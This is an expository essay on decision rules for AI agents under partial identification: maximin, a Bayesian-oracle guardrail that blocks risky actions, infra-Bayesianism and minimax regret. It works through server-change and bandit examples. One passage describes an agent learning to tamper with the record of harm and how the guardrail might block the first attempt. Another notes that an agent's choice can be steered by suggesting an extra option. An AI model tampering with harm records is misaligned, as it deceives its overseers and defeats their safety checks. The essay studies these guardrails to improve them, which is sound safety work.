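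The server example differs in two ways. First, the agent used the rule after reading the log and treated the shares in the log as exact, which excluded states in which the change always fails. Second, the result of leaving the servers alone is also uncertain. If the agent had to choose a plan before reading any log and could rule nothing out, one possible state would be that every server fails whatever the agent does. Every plan would then have a floor of zero, and the rule would favour none of them. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that such ties are typical when both options can be arbitrarily bad.

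After the agent reads the log, the tie disappears and the data affect the choice. With 40% of the servers changed, the second condition holds because leaving them alone gives its worst result, 0.42, in a state where the change gives only 0.36. With 60% changed, the condition fails because the change gives at least 0.54 wherever leaving the servers alone gives its worst result, 0.28.

The theorem applies more directly when the agent knows the result of doing nothing. If the new batch contained only the kind of server that engineers had always left alone, 70% would run without the change. Nobody would have tried the change on such servers, so it might break all of them, and a maximin agent would never apply it. The agent also would not pay to learn more. In the original example, suppose an engineer knows u and v exactly and charges a small fee to reveal them. In the worst state, the engineer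 would advise leaving the servers alone, so asking guarantees 0.42 minus the fee, while not asking guarantees 0.42. The Bayesian agent with the uniform prior would pay up to about 0.07 for the same information.

One objection to maximin is that it leads to paralysis. Almost any action could turn out worse than doing nothing in some conceivable state, so an agent that considers every such state will seldom act or give up anything to learn more. One reply is to consider fewer states. If the agent can assume that the engineers changed the more fragile servers, the floors become 0.90 with the change and 0.42 without it, and the agent applies the change. But the guarantee then depends on an assumption that the agent cannot confirm from the log.

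Another reply is to measure gains against a baseline. Savochkin's *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making* describes a decision maker who discards any option that cannot guarantee a certain level of utility relative to a default under every plausible prior. This rule alone doesn't let the agent in the server example make the change, because the change could lower the share of working servers by 0.46. The people in charge would have to accept a possible loss of that size or narrow the bounds.

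### A guardrail based on the worst plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose restricting the set by dropping states that the evidence has made improbable. They design a *guardrail*, a check that runs before each action of an AI system and blocks the action if the risk of harm is too high. They treat harm as an event that either happens or does not, and define a *theory* as a full account of the world that assigns probabilities to observations and to harm.

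They introduce the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' risk estimates may outvote the one who is right, whereas the true risk cannot exceed the highest estimate. Because real theories differ in plausibility, the guardrail uses the highest risk among only those that remain plausible enough.

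A threshold α between 0 and 1 determines which theories count. The system ranks the theories by posterior probability, from the most to the least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the running total down to and including that theory. The following figures are invented:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Running total | Probability ÷ running total | Risk of harm from the action |
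|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With α at 0.2, the system keeps theories A and B and puts the risk at 0.02. With α at 0.1, it also keeps C and puts the risk at 0.30. With α at 0.04, it keeps all four and puts the risk at 0.90. A Bayesian who averaged over the theories would put the risk at about 0.10. A guardrail with a high α can be less cautious than averaging over all the theories, because it ignores the improbable ones.

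The main guarantee, Proposition 4.5, concerns data that may depend on one another and on what the agent does. Choose a tolerated chance of error δ, and let π* be the prior probability of the true theory. If

α < δ π*,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of harm never exceeds the highest risk among the plausible theories, for any action at any time. The reasoning rests on how the true theory fares as data arrive. Its posterior probability can fall through bad luck, but the expected value of 1 divided by that probability never rises. An inequality from the 1930s, due to Jean Ville, then implies that the posterior probability of the truth has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δπ*. If it stays above α, the true theory stays in the set, and the highest risk in the set is at least the true one.

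If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a thousand and the designers tolerate a 5% chance of error, α must be below 0.00005. With α this small, the system has to consider theories that the evidence has made very improbable, and some of these may imply that harmless actions are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might reduce it.

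The true theory must also have some prior probability. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a system considers only two theories of a fair coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time or that it does so 40% of the time. As tosses accumulate, the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one wrong theory and near certainty in the other.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the work, argues that nobody can check this condition independently in an open-ended setting. Confirming that some theory in the set models the world well enough to predict harm would already require the assurance that the guardrail was meant to provide. The objection is strong for an agent acting in the open world but weaker for a narrow problem. In the server example, both unseen success rates must lie between 0 and 1, so bounds that use no assumptions always include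 the true values.

### Theories that no observation separates

Bengio and colleagues also prove the stronger result that the posterior converges on the true theory when the data are independent and come from a fixed source. That result assumes that no two theories predict the same observations. The assumption fails under partial identification, but Proposition 4.5 does not require it and still applies.

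In their example, the harm data could show either whether harm has occurred or whether harm has been recorded. While the recording works, these two theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. If the recording ever fails, the data will match the record, so the theory about recorded harm will predict them better and the theory about actual harm will become less probable, perhaps dramatically so. An agent that learned to tamper with the record would therefore produce evidence for the recorded-harm theory, which ignores tampering.

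The worst-case rule has an advantage here over averaging. As α approaches 0, the probability that the set contains both theories until the recording fails approaches 1. If the theory about actual harm treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt, even if that theory has little weight. The guardrail offers no such assurance once tampering has succeeded.

The two invented histories of the servers can be treated in the same way. Suppose an agent assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to the history in which the engineers changed the newest servers and 0.9 to the one in which they changed the troublesome servers. More logs of this kind will never change those probabilities. If α is 0.1 or less, the guardrail keeps both histories and can block the change because it would do harm under the first. If α is higher, the guardrail permanently excludes the first history. So although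 the guardrail doesn't average over the unknown, it still needs a prior, and when data cannot separate the theories, that prior and the choice of α together determine how cautious the agent is.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with uncertain rewards. The agent knew which of ten features each of the ten arms had. A hidden list determined which features added to an arm's average reward, and the actual rewards varied around that average. The agent initially treated all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely, then updated those probabilities after each reward.

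If a single reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Bengio and colleagues set the limit near the average reward expected from the best arm, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. An episode also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail blocked every arm. They ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail, with several risk thresholds for blocking an arm. For comparison, they included a guardrail that used the posterior average risk and one that used the true risk, which a real guardrail would not know.

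With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α close to 1, it seldom blocked an arm, and deaths were frequent. The agent earned more as a result, but at the most permissive risk limit, 0.1, explosions came so early at high α that rewards began to fall. Deaths were common at that limit even with the cheating guardrail, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk give about a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

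The guardrail that used the posterior average had no deaths at strict risk limits and many at loose ones. At intermediate values of α, the worst-case guardrail performed about as well as this simpler one, with more deaths and less reward in some settings and the reverse in others. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the worst-case guardrail at settings where the agent can still do useful work.

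The theorem guarantees little for the settings that worked best in practice. Each hidden list had a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, so Proposition 4.5 guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. In a separate test without blocking, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But when α was high, the estimate was usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50%. The good overall record came from actions that were less dangerous and so mattered less.

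The experiment was also easier than the problem of partial identification. The true list was always among the theories, and harm depended only on the reward, which the agent observed. Any two theories that predicted the same rewards therefore predicted the same risk, and more data would eventually have revealed it. The experiment therefore tests caution only while an agent is still learning, and doesn't cover things the agent can never learn.

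### Infra-Bayesianism: hypotheses that leave something open

Another design relaxes the requirement that the agent's hypotheses include the true theory. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy explained why an agent in the real world cannot meet this requirement. The agent must be able to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. But the world contains the agent, so an exact theory of the world would have to describe the agent too. In response, Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis need not describe the world completely.

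An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, such as all those in which an action succeeds at least 40% of the time. Such a hypothesis can be true even if the agent could never work out the exact probabilities. The agent values a plan by its *lower expectation*, the lowest expected result over all the distributions in the set, and chooses the plan with the highest lower expectation. For a single hypothesis, this is the rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from their axioms.

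An agent can also give weights to several such hypotheses, take the worst case within each, and average the results using those weights. Suppose an agent gives weight q to the hypothesis that the engineers changed the more fragile servers and 1 − q to a hypothesis with no assumptions. Leaving the servers alone has a floor of 0.42 under both. Applying the change has a floor of 0.90 under the first and 0.36 under the second, so its value is 0.36 + 0.54q, and the agent applies the change if q is above one-ninth. This answers the charge of paralysis more flexibly than dropping states does. But, as with a weighted pair of priors, the agent cannot use a log of this kind to correct q.

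The method also addresses the conflict between earlier plans and later choices that can arise with sets of priors. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose an agent wins a prize of 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. Otherwise, it wins only if it has guessed correctly between red and black. Planning to guess black guarantees a two-thirds chance of winning, because 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow. Planning to guess red guarantees only one-third, because there may be no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to guess black.

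Now someone draws a ball and reports that it is not yellow. If the agent updates each possible mixture by Bayes' rule and then looks at the worst case, its preference reverses. Red still guarantees one-third, but black guarantees nothing because there may be no black balls. The agent would abandon its plan after news it had fully anticipated.

An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by recording what its plan would have earned in the cases the news ruled out. If there are y yellow balls, that amount is y/90. Guessing black is then worth (60 − y)/90 + y/90, which is two-thirds for any y, and guessing red is worth 30/90 + y/90, which may be as little as one-third, so the agent still guesses black. In general, each member of the set consists of a weighted probability distribution and a constant. When an observation arrives, the agent removes the excluded cases from the distribution and adds their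 value under its plan to the constant.

This makes later choices consistent with earlier plans, but some will find it odd that the agent in the example lets winnings it can no longer receive affect its choice. A defender would reply that the agent would otherwise adopt plans it can foresee it will not carry out.

### Tests on small bandits

For years, infra-Bayesianism was almost entirely theoretical. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present a first working implementation, for simple problems with a finite number of outcomes. They first checked whether it matched an ordinary Bayesian agent when each hypothesis contained a single distribution. The two agents' results were identical in four two-armed bandit problems.

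In the next test, the first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step for reasons unknown to the agent, so past results were no guide. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent needs a prior within the two ranges, and with some priors it chooses the first arm. At worst it then loses 0.5 per step compared with the better arm, while the infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3. However, the Bayesian agents in this comparison were certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have favoured the second arm.

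Their trap experiment is more informative because the agents could learn. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agents didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability and guarded against the worse of the two possibilities, but it used an ordinary prior over which arm was the 0.7 arm.

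The table shows results for agents that always chose the arm they valued most. Regret here is the expected reward lost over the whole run compared with the best policy for the true world.

| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
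| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, a standard way to add randomness to the Bayesian agent's choices, barely helped. With the wrong prior, the agent's catastrophe rate was still 64.5%.

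When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the 1.5% catastrophe rate by giving up nearly all the extra reward that the better arm offered. Each use of the worse arm added 0.4 to regret, so the agent's median regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such choices, compared with one for the Bayesian agent. The experiment supports maximin where a good prior is unavailable and the possible loss is very large, but it also shows how much reward the rule can sacrifice when the feared state is rare.

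Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take both a visible box and a closed box, or only the closed one. The visible box held 1, and the closed box held 10 only if a predictor had expected the agent to take it alone. Taking only the closed box is better on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched to that choice at that threshold. But the agent had received the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test shows that the method can represent an environment that responds to the agent's policy, but not that the agent can discover one.

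### Learning the bounds while acting

In these tests the infra-Bayesian agent's regret can still grow in proportion to the number of steps. Researchers who study changing environments usually measure regret against the best fixed action in hindsight, but in some tasks the smallest regret that any agent can guarantee by that standard grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, avoid this problem by using a lower standard. For each hypothesis, they find the action with the best guaranteed reward, and count as regret only the amount by which the agent falls short of that guarantee. Over T rounds this is

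T × (best guaranteed reward per round) − (expected total reward),

taken in the worst environment that fits the hypothesis. This differs from regret as defined earlier, which compares an action with the best one in the true state.

At first, the agent does not know which hypotheses are true. In each round it acts, observes the outcome and revises its view of the hypotheses. Outcomes may come from any distribution that a true hypothesis allows, and they may depend on the agent's earlier actions. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot might have fairly exact probabilities for how objects move but only sets of probabilities for how people behave. The robot can learn the limits of people's behaviour without predicting what they will do within those limits.

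To learn these limits, Appel and Kosoy use an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a simulated bettor that gains wealth when the hypothesis is true and the agent's predictions conflict with it. The algorithm sets the predictions so that the bettors' total wealth cannot grow, which limits how long the predictions can conflict with a true hypothesis. Another bettor gains whenever the predictions are too optimistic. Without it, the agent could keep predicting 0.9 for an arm that always yields 0.8, because 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis that the arm yields at least 0.7.

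For tasks that run over repeated episodes, with H steps per episode, S possible situations and A actions, they prove that regret after T episodes grows no faster than about

H √(S³AT),

leaving out logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound, which made a weaker assumption about the size of rewards, grew with T to the power of two-thirds. To halve the average shortfall per episode, the agent now needs about four times as many episodes, where the earlier bound implied eight. For another class of problems, robust linear bandits, they reduce the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from its square to the dimension itself.

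These results also partly answer the objection that maximin leads to paralysis. If a precise hypothesis is true and the agent considers it, the agent will eventually earn about as much as that hypothesis guarantees, even though vaguer hypotheses that guarantee less are also true. An agent that could change a few servers at a time and watch the results might learn that the change reliably helps, but an agent with only the engineers' log cannot. The algorithm is too slow for practical use, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast one can match its performance on tasks with repeated episodes.

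## The minimax-regret view: stay close to the best choice in every state

A maximin agent compares actions by their lowest results, even if the choice hardly matters in the states where those results occur. In the worst state for the servers, where u and v are 0, a wrong choice lowers the result by only 0.06. If u is 1 and v is 0, leaving the servers alone lowers it by 0.54, but this state doesn't affect the maximin agent's choice.

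Leonard Savage proposed a correction in 1951, when he reviewed Wald's book. He suggested judging actions by their largest regret instead of their lowest welfare, so the agent chooses the action c that minimises

max over s of [ regret of c in s ].

Savage's own axioms led him to expected utility three years later, but the regret rule has found other defenders.

Manski, one of them, argues that maximum regret measures how far an action can be from the best one, so an action with small maximum regret is "uniformly near optimal across all states". The rule agrees with maximin if the best achievable welfare is the same in every state, because subtracting a constant doesn't change how the actions rank. For the servers, the best achievable welfare runs from 0.42 to 0.96, so the two rules can disagree. Manski also describes applying the rule to climate policy with two colleagues. They treated each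 credible climate model as possibly correct and minimised the largest regret over the models, instead of averaging their forecasts.

Regret also gives an agent a reason to use data of doubtful quality. Che, Li and Luo (2026) point out in *Learning Against Nature* that a maximin agent would assume the data are worthless and ignore them, whereas ignoring data that turn out to be informative causes regret. In their simplest case, an agent receives one signal about which of two equally likely states is true. The signal may be anything from worthless to perfectly reliable, so the right probability for the state it favours may be anything from 0.5 to 1. The agent minimises its largest squared error by choosing 0.75.

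This caution slows learning. If the agent receives n signals of a fixed quality that is better than guessing, it eventually learns the state, but its error shrinks like e^(−C√n), where C is a constant. Quadrupling the number of signals therefore only doubles the exponent, whereas it would quadruple the exponent for an observer who knew the signals' quality.

### What share of the servers to change

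Let A be leaving the servers alone and B be applying the change. Let M(B) be the largest possible gain from the change, 0.54, and M(A) the largest possible loss, 0.46. Suppose the agent changes a randomly chosen share δ of the servers.

- If the change helps, the agent misses the gain on the servers it left alone. Its regret is at most (1 − δ)M(B).
- If the change harms, the agent causes the loss on the servers it changed. Its regret is at most δM(A).

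A larger δ lowers the first figure and raises the second. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal, which gives

δ = M(B) / (M(A) + M(B)).

The maximum regret at this share is M(A)M(B) / (M(A) + M(B)). For the servers, δ is 0.54 and the maximum regret is 0.46 × 0.54, or about 0.25.

| Policy | Regret if u = 1, v = 0 | Regret if u = 0, v = 1 | Largest regret | Lowest welfare |
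|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all alone | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Change 54% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Change all | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

Compared with leaving every server alone, changing 54% cuts the largest regret by more than half and lowers the guaranteed share of working servers by only 0.03. Manski attributes the benefit to diversification. Changing all the servers or none of them risks being wrong for the whole batch, while changing only some makes both kinds of error but limits each to part of the batch.

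Still, a possible loss of 0.25 is hardly "near optimal". Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives the maximum regret as δ(1 − δ) when the range for the effect has width 1, as it always does without assumptions. This is at most 0.25, so the server example is close to the worst case. Assumptions help somewhat. If the engineers chose the better option for each group, the effect lies in [−0.42, 0.36], the share falls to 46% and the maximum regret to 0.19.

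If the agent may not mix, it applies the change to every server, because its maximum regret is 0.46 if it changes them all and 0.54 if it changes none. A maximin agent would change none. Without mixing, the minimax-regret agent's maximum regret rises from 0.25 to 0.46. A ban on mixing at most doubles the maximum regret, and it comes closest to doubling it when the possible gain and loss are about equal.

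The rule can also look reckless. In the earlier example of servers that engineers had always left alone, 70% would run without the change, so the largest possible gain from it is 0.30 and the largest possible loss is 0.70. A minimax-regret agent that is allowed to mix would apply the change to 30% of the batch, while a maximin agent would apply it to none. Many engineers would object to an agent trying an untested change on nearly a third of live servers merely because a benefit can't be ruled out. A minimax-regret agent that is not allowed to mix would leave the batch alone.

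These calculations treat every working server as equally valuable. If each loss matters more when fewer servers are running, welfare could instead be the logarithm of the share that runs. Regret then depends on ratios. Leaving all the servers alone could yield as little as 0.42/0.96 of the best result, and changing them all could yield as little as 0.36/0.82. Both ratios are about 44%, so the two errors are almost equally serious and the best share falls to about 50%. In general, Manski's formula for logarithmic welfare is

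δ = a₁(b₁ − a₀) / [a₁(b₁ − a₀) + b₁(a₁ − b₀)],

where a₀ and a₁ are the lowest and highest welfare from leaving the servers alone, and b₀ and b₁ are the lowest and highest from changing them. Taking logarithms makes no difference to the maximin choice, which depends only on how results rank.

### How the criteria compare

Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, compares the main criteria. One is the *Hurwicz rule*, which weights an action's best result by α and its worst by 1 − α, where α expresses how optimistic the decision maker is. Another, which Cui associates with health care, keeps the standard treatment unless the alternative is certain to be better. The table applies the criteria to the servers, where the standard treatment is to leave them alone.

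| Criterion | What the agent compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximax (optimist) | Highest welfare: 0.96 with the change, 0.82 without | Change |
| Maximin (pessimist) | Lowest welfare: 0.36 with the change, 0.42 without | Leave alone |
| Hurwicz | 0.36 + 0.6α with the change, 0.42 + 0.4α without | Change if α is above 0.3 |
| Minimax regret, no mixing | Largest regret: 0.46 with the change, 0.54 without | Change |
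| Minimax regret, mixing allowed | Largest regret at each share | Change 54% |
| Keep the standard | Lowest possible effect, −0.46, with zero | Leave alone |

Cui notes that minimax regret without mixing always agrees with the Hurwicz rule at α = ½. For the servers, the change could gain as much as 0.96 − 0.42 = 0.54 or lose as much as 0.82 − 0.36 = 0.46. Comparing these two differences is equivalent to comparing 0.96 + 0.36 with 0.82 + 0.42, so the possible gain is larger exactly when the change has the higher midpoint. The midpoints are 0.66 and 0.62, which are also the figures a Bayesian with the uniform prior uses. The two rules match only if one action can be at its best while the other is at its worst, as is possible here.

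This weakens the claim that the regret rule avoids priors. When the rule cannot mix actions, it chooses like a Bayesian whose averages lie in the middle of each range. The two differ when mixing is allowed, because a Bayesian with the uniform prior would still change every server.

### When tailoring the choice makes it worse

Cui constructs an example in which an agent chooses worse when it knows more about each case. A population consists of two equally large groups, and a treatment raises everyone's chance of success by 0.2. No hidden factor distorts the data, but the analyst does not know this and relies on bounds. To narrow them, the analyst uses an *instrument*, a factor that makes treatment more likely and affects the outcome only through the treatment. For example, living near a college may serve as an instrument for higher education.

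Cui's formulas and probabilities give the following bounds and choices:

| Group | Bounds on the effect | Choice without mixing | Share treated with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.293 to 0.307 | Treat | 51% |
| Second | −0.302 to 0.298 | Do not treat | 50% |
| Whole population | −0.298 to 0.302 | Treat | 50% |

An analyst who makes one choice for the whole population correctly treats everyone. An analyst who chooses separately for each group leaves the second group untreated, so that group's success rate is 13% instead of 33%. Cui calls this "1 + 1 < 2" because tailoring the decision and guarding against hidden confounding each work alone here, but combining them leads to the wrong choice.

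The tailored rule does achieve its aim of lowering the largest possible regret, which is 0.296, compared with 0.298 for the population-wide rule. But that regret occurs in the worst state, which is not the true one. The example also depends on ranges that are almost balanced around zero, so a difference of less than 0.01 reverses an all-or-nothing choice. When mixing is allowed, tailoring doesn't change the overall success rate here, so the paradox disappears, but about half the population misses a treatment that would have helped.

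Cui recommends running an ordinary analysis first and using the bounds to check it. In data on 3,010 young American men, the bounds showed that education beyond high school would raise the chance of an above-median wage for only 323. Decisions for anyone whose bounds include zero would follow the ordinary analysis. Most decisions would then depend on the assumption of no hidden confounding, which analysts use bounds to avoid.

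### Noisy data and undominated plans

The 54% rule assumes the shares in the log are exact. When estimates are noisy, the agent needs a plan that assigns an action, or a probability of acting, to every estimate it might see. Dominance usually rules out many such plans. For example, if the agent has a single estimate of the effect itself, with normally distributed errors, dominance rules out every plan except those that act only when the estimate exceeds some cutoff, and always act then.

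Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that under partial identification, no plan is dominated if the data leave the sign of the effect open over some range of the true averages behind the estimates. Dominance therefore cannot rule out even a plan that adopts a policy only when its estimated effect is negative.

To see why, suppose that one plan dominates another. The policy may help or harm under the same true averages. The dominating plan must adopt it at least as often as the other plan when it helps, and at most as often when it harms. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so the two plans must adopt the policy equally often. With normal errors, plans that adopt it equally often across a whole range of averages must be the same plan.

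The theorem depends on the type of noise. Suppose instead that an estimate can never be off by more than 1, and that the effect the agent cares about can differ from the estimated one by at most 1. Then the policy must help if the estimate is above 2 and must harm if it is below −2. A plan that adopts the policy in the first case, rejects it in the second, and tosses a coin otherwise now dominates always tossing a coin.

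So dominance cannot narrow the choice in these problems, and the agent needs a stronger criterion. Minimax regret is one candidate, but it may not determine the choice either.

### Many rules with the same maximum regret

Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, explain this with an example in which a trial in one population is used to decide for a target population, where the effect may differ by up to k. The trial's estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

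If k is below about 1.25σ (the exact factor is √(π/2)), the only rule that minimises maximum regret is to adopt the policy if the estimate is positive. This rule treats the two populations as if they were the same. It still hedges without deliberate randomisation, because when the trial effect is near zero, noise makes the sign of the estimate close to random.

As the noise shrinks relative to k, that accidental hedging disappears. Even a small positive trial effect would then lead to adoption almost every time, although the policy might do considerable harm in the target population. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when the noise is this small, infinitely many rules minimise the maximum regret. Any of these rules that never lowers the chance of adoption as the estimate rises must sometimes randomise.

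Many rules minimize the maximum regret because the worst case occurs when the trial effect is zero and the target effect is k or −k. Any rule that adopts the policy half the time on average in that case has an expected regret of k/2. The rule can respond to the estimate in various ways, as long as its expected regret is no higher in any other state.

Earlier work had already found one such rule. Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, derives it for a broad class of problems. It raises the chance of adoption along a smooth curve that never quite reaches 0 or 1. Montiel Olea and colleagues add a rule that follows a straight line instead. The chance of adoption is 0 when the estimate is below −k*, 1 when it is above k*, and (estimate + k*)/(2k*) in between. The cutoff k* is the positive solution of

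k* = k[1 − 2Φ(−k*/σ)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It is always smaller than k.

If k is 1 and σ is 0.5, for example, k* is about 0.94. The two rules then compare as follows:

| Estimate | Estimated bounds on the target effect | Straight-line rule | Smooth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.70 to 1.30 | 66% | 69% |
| 0.95 | −0.05 to 1.95 | 100% | 94% |
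| 1.50 | 0.50 to 2.50 | 100% | 99% |

Among optimal rules that treat positive and negative estimates symmetrically and respond most steeply near zero, the straight-line rule randomises over the narrowest range of estimates. It never randomises when the estimated bounds exclude zero, whereas the smooth rule always leaves some chance of choosing the apparently worse option. For many values of k and σ, the straight-line rule also has lower worst-case regret at almost every value of the trial effect, although both rules have the same overall maximum. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) calls the two contributions complementary, since Yata gives a formula for one optimal rule and Montiel Olea and colleagues describe the set it belongs to.

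If the agent knows the identified quantities exactly, only one share minimises the maximum regret. For the servers, that share is 54%. As σ approaches zero, the straight-line rule approaches this share, but the smooth rule does not.

Qiu and Stoye apply the straight-line rule to a Colombian programme that subsidises college for students above a threshold ability score, and ask whether to raise the threshold. The data show the subsidy's effect only for students near the current threshold, so the bounds widen as the threshold moves further away. Raising it appears to lose about $6,350 per affected student. For an 8-point rise, the recommended probability of raising the threshold is 0 under every limit they try on how fast the effect can change with ability. For a 38-point rise, it is 0 under the strictest limit, 11% under the middle one and 24% under the loosest.

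An agent can also use this rule to find how much hidden confounding it can tolerate before it should hedge. For a positive estimate, a standard check finds the bias that would bring the lower bound to zero. Montiel Olea and colleagues instead find the largest bias at which minimax regret still supports adopting the policy outright. For an estimate of one standard error, the limit is 1 standard error under the standard check and about 1.46 under their rule. For an estimate of two standard errors, the limits are 2 and about 2.1. The agent still has to judge how large the bias might be.

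Other measures of regret change the answer again. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, minimise the largest average *squared* regret, which penalises plans that sometimes do very badly because of sampling luck. The best rule is then always fractional, even if the effect is point identified. With point identification, the rule treats about 92% of the population when the estimate is one standard error above zero. The share moves towards one half as the identified set widens.

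If the decision maker cares about a quantile, such as the median outcome, minimax regret may give no guidance. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) proves that every rule minimises the maximum regret in some common trial designs, including random assignment. Choosing the rule that randomises least doesn't help in those designs, because always treating and never treating are both options and neither randomises.

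### One grave decision

Changing 54% of a large batch spreads the risk. But suppose the agent must decide whether to apply a change to one database on which every server depends, with the same bounds on the chance that it keeps running. Under the formula, the agent should apply the change with a probability of 0.54. Before the random draw, its expected regret is still at most 0.25. Afterwards, its regret could be as high as 0.46 if it made the change, or 0.54 if it didn't.

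Manski's *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) distinguishes a health planner, who can spread patients across several doses of a drug, from a clinician, who must pick one dose for one patient. Trials of cancer drugs often compare no drug, or an established therapy, with the highest dose patients can tolerate, without testing the doses in between. If the benefits and side effects can only grow with the dose, the trial results still bound the effects of the untested doses.

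Suppose, with invented figures, that average welfare is 0.50 with no drug, 0.60 with the highest dose and between 0.45 and 0.80 with a middle dose. The middle dose could be better than the highest one by up to 0.20 or worse by up to 0.15. A planner who minimises maximum regret gives the middle dose to 0.20/0.35, or 57%, of patients and the highest dose to the rest. A clinician who follows the same rule but must choose one dose picks the middle one, because the largest possible gain exceeds the largest possible loss. In Manski's calculations, such a clinician sometimes chooses a dose no trial has tested.

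The agent can follow the clinician and use the rule without mixing, in which case it applies the change to the database. The toss still has a lower expected regret in the worst state than either action, but that is a weak reason to use it in a single grave case, since no prior makes the toss better than both actions and the people affected experience only its result.

Simply banning randomisation does not remove the problem. Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that an agent can imitate a coin toss by basing its choice on irrelevant details of the data, such as the last digit of an estimate. An effective ban would also have to restrict the agent to sensible plans, such as acting when an estimate exceeds a cutoff.

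Diversification raises another concern when the cases are people. Manski reports that nobody objects when an investor diversifies, but many object when a planner gives different treatments to people who appear identical, because they think this violates the principle of treating equals equally. He replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, even though they end up with different ones. Whether this is enough depends on whether fairness concerns chances or results, a question the minimax-regret criterion doesn't resolve. Diversification can also produce evidence about which treatment works, which is useful when decisions repeat.

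Mixing also works only if treating one case does not affect the others. Servers in a cluster, for example, may fail because their configurations differ. Changing 54% of them could then be worse than changing all or none, and the agent would have to make one decision for the whole cluster.

### When an extra option changes the choice

An action's regret depends on the other actions available. Herman Chernoff, a statistician, objected in 1954 that this can make the rule switch between two options when someone adds a third that it does not choose. Suppose there are two states, and an agent that may not mix has these options:

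| Option | Welfare in state 1 | Welfare in state 2 | Largest regret with A and B | Largest regret with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 12 | −5 | – | 15 |

With only A and B, the agent picks A. Adding C raises the best result in state 1 from 6 to 12, which doubles A's largest regret, so the agent switches to B even though nothing about A or B has changed. Mixing makes the switch smaller but does not prevent it. With two options the agent gives A a weight of 54%, and with three it gives A 8%, B 92% and C 0%.

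This is a practical problem for AI agents because they often draw up their own lists of possible actions. An agent could reverse its decision because it thought of one more command that it then rejected. Someone could also get the agent to choose B by suggesting C.

One reply is that C is relevant even though the agent rejects it. If the aim is to stay close to the best achievable result, and C makes 12 achievable in state 1, then A falls further short there than it seemed to. This is persuasive only if C is a real option. The designers should therefore define the set of actions by what the agent is able and permitted to do, not by what it happens to list. The choice would then change only when those abilities or permissions change, for example when the agent gains the option to ask an engineer.

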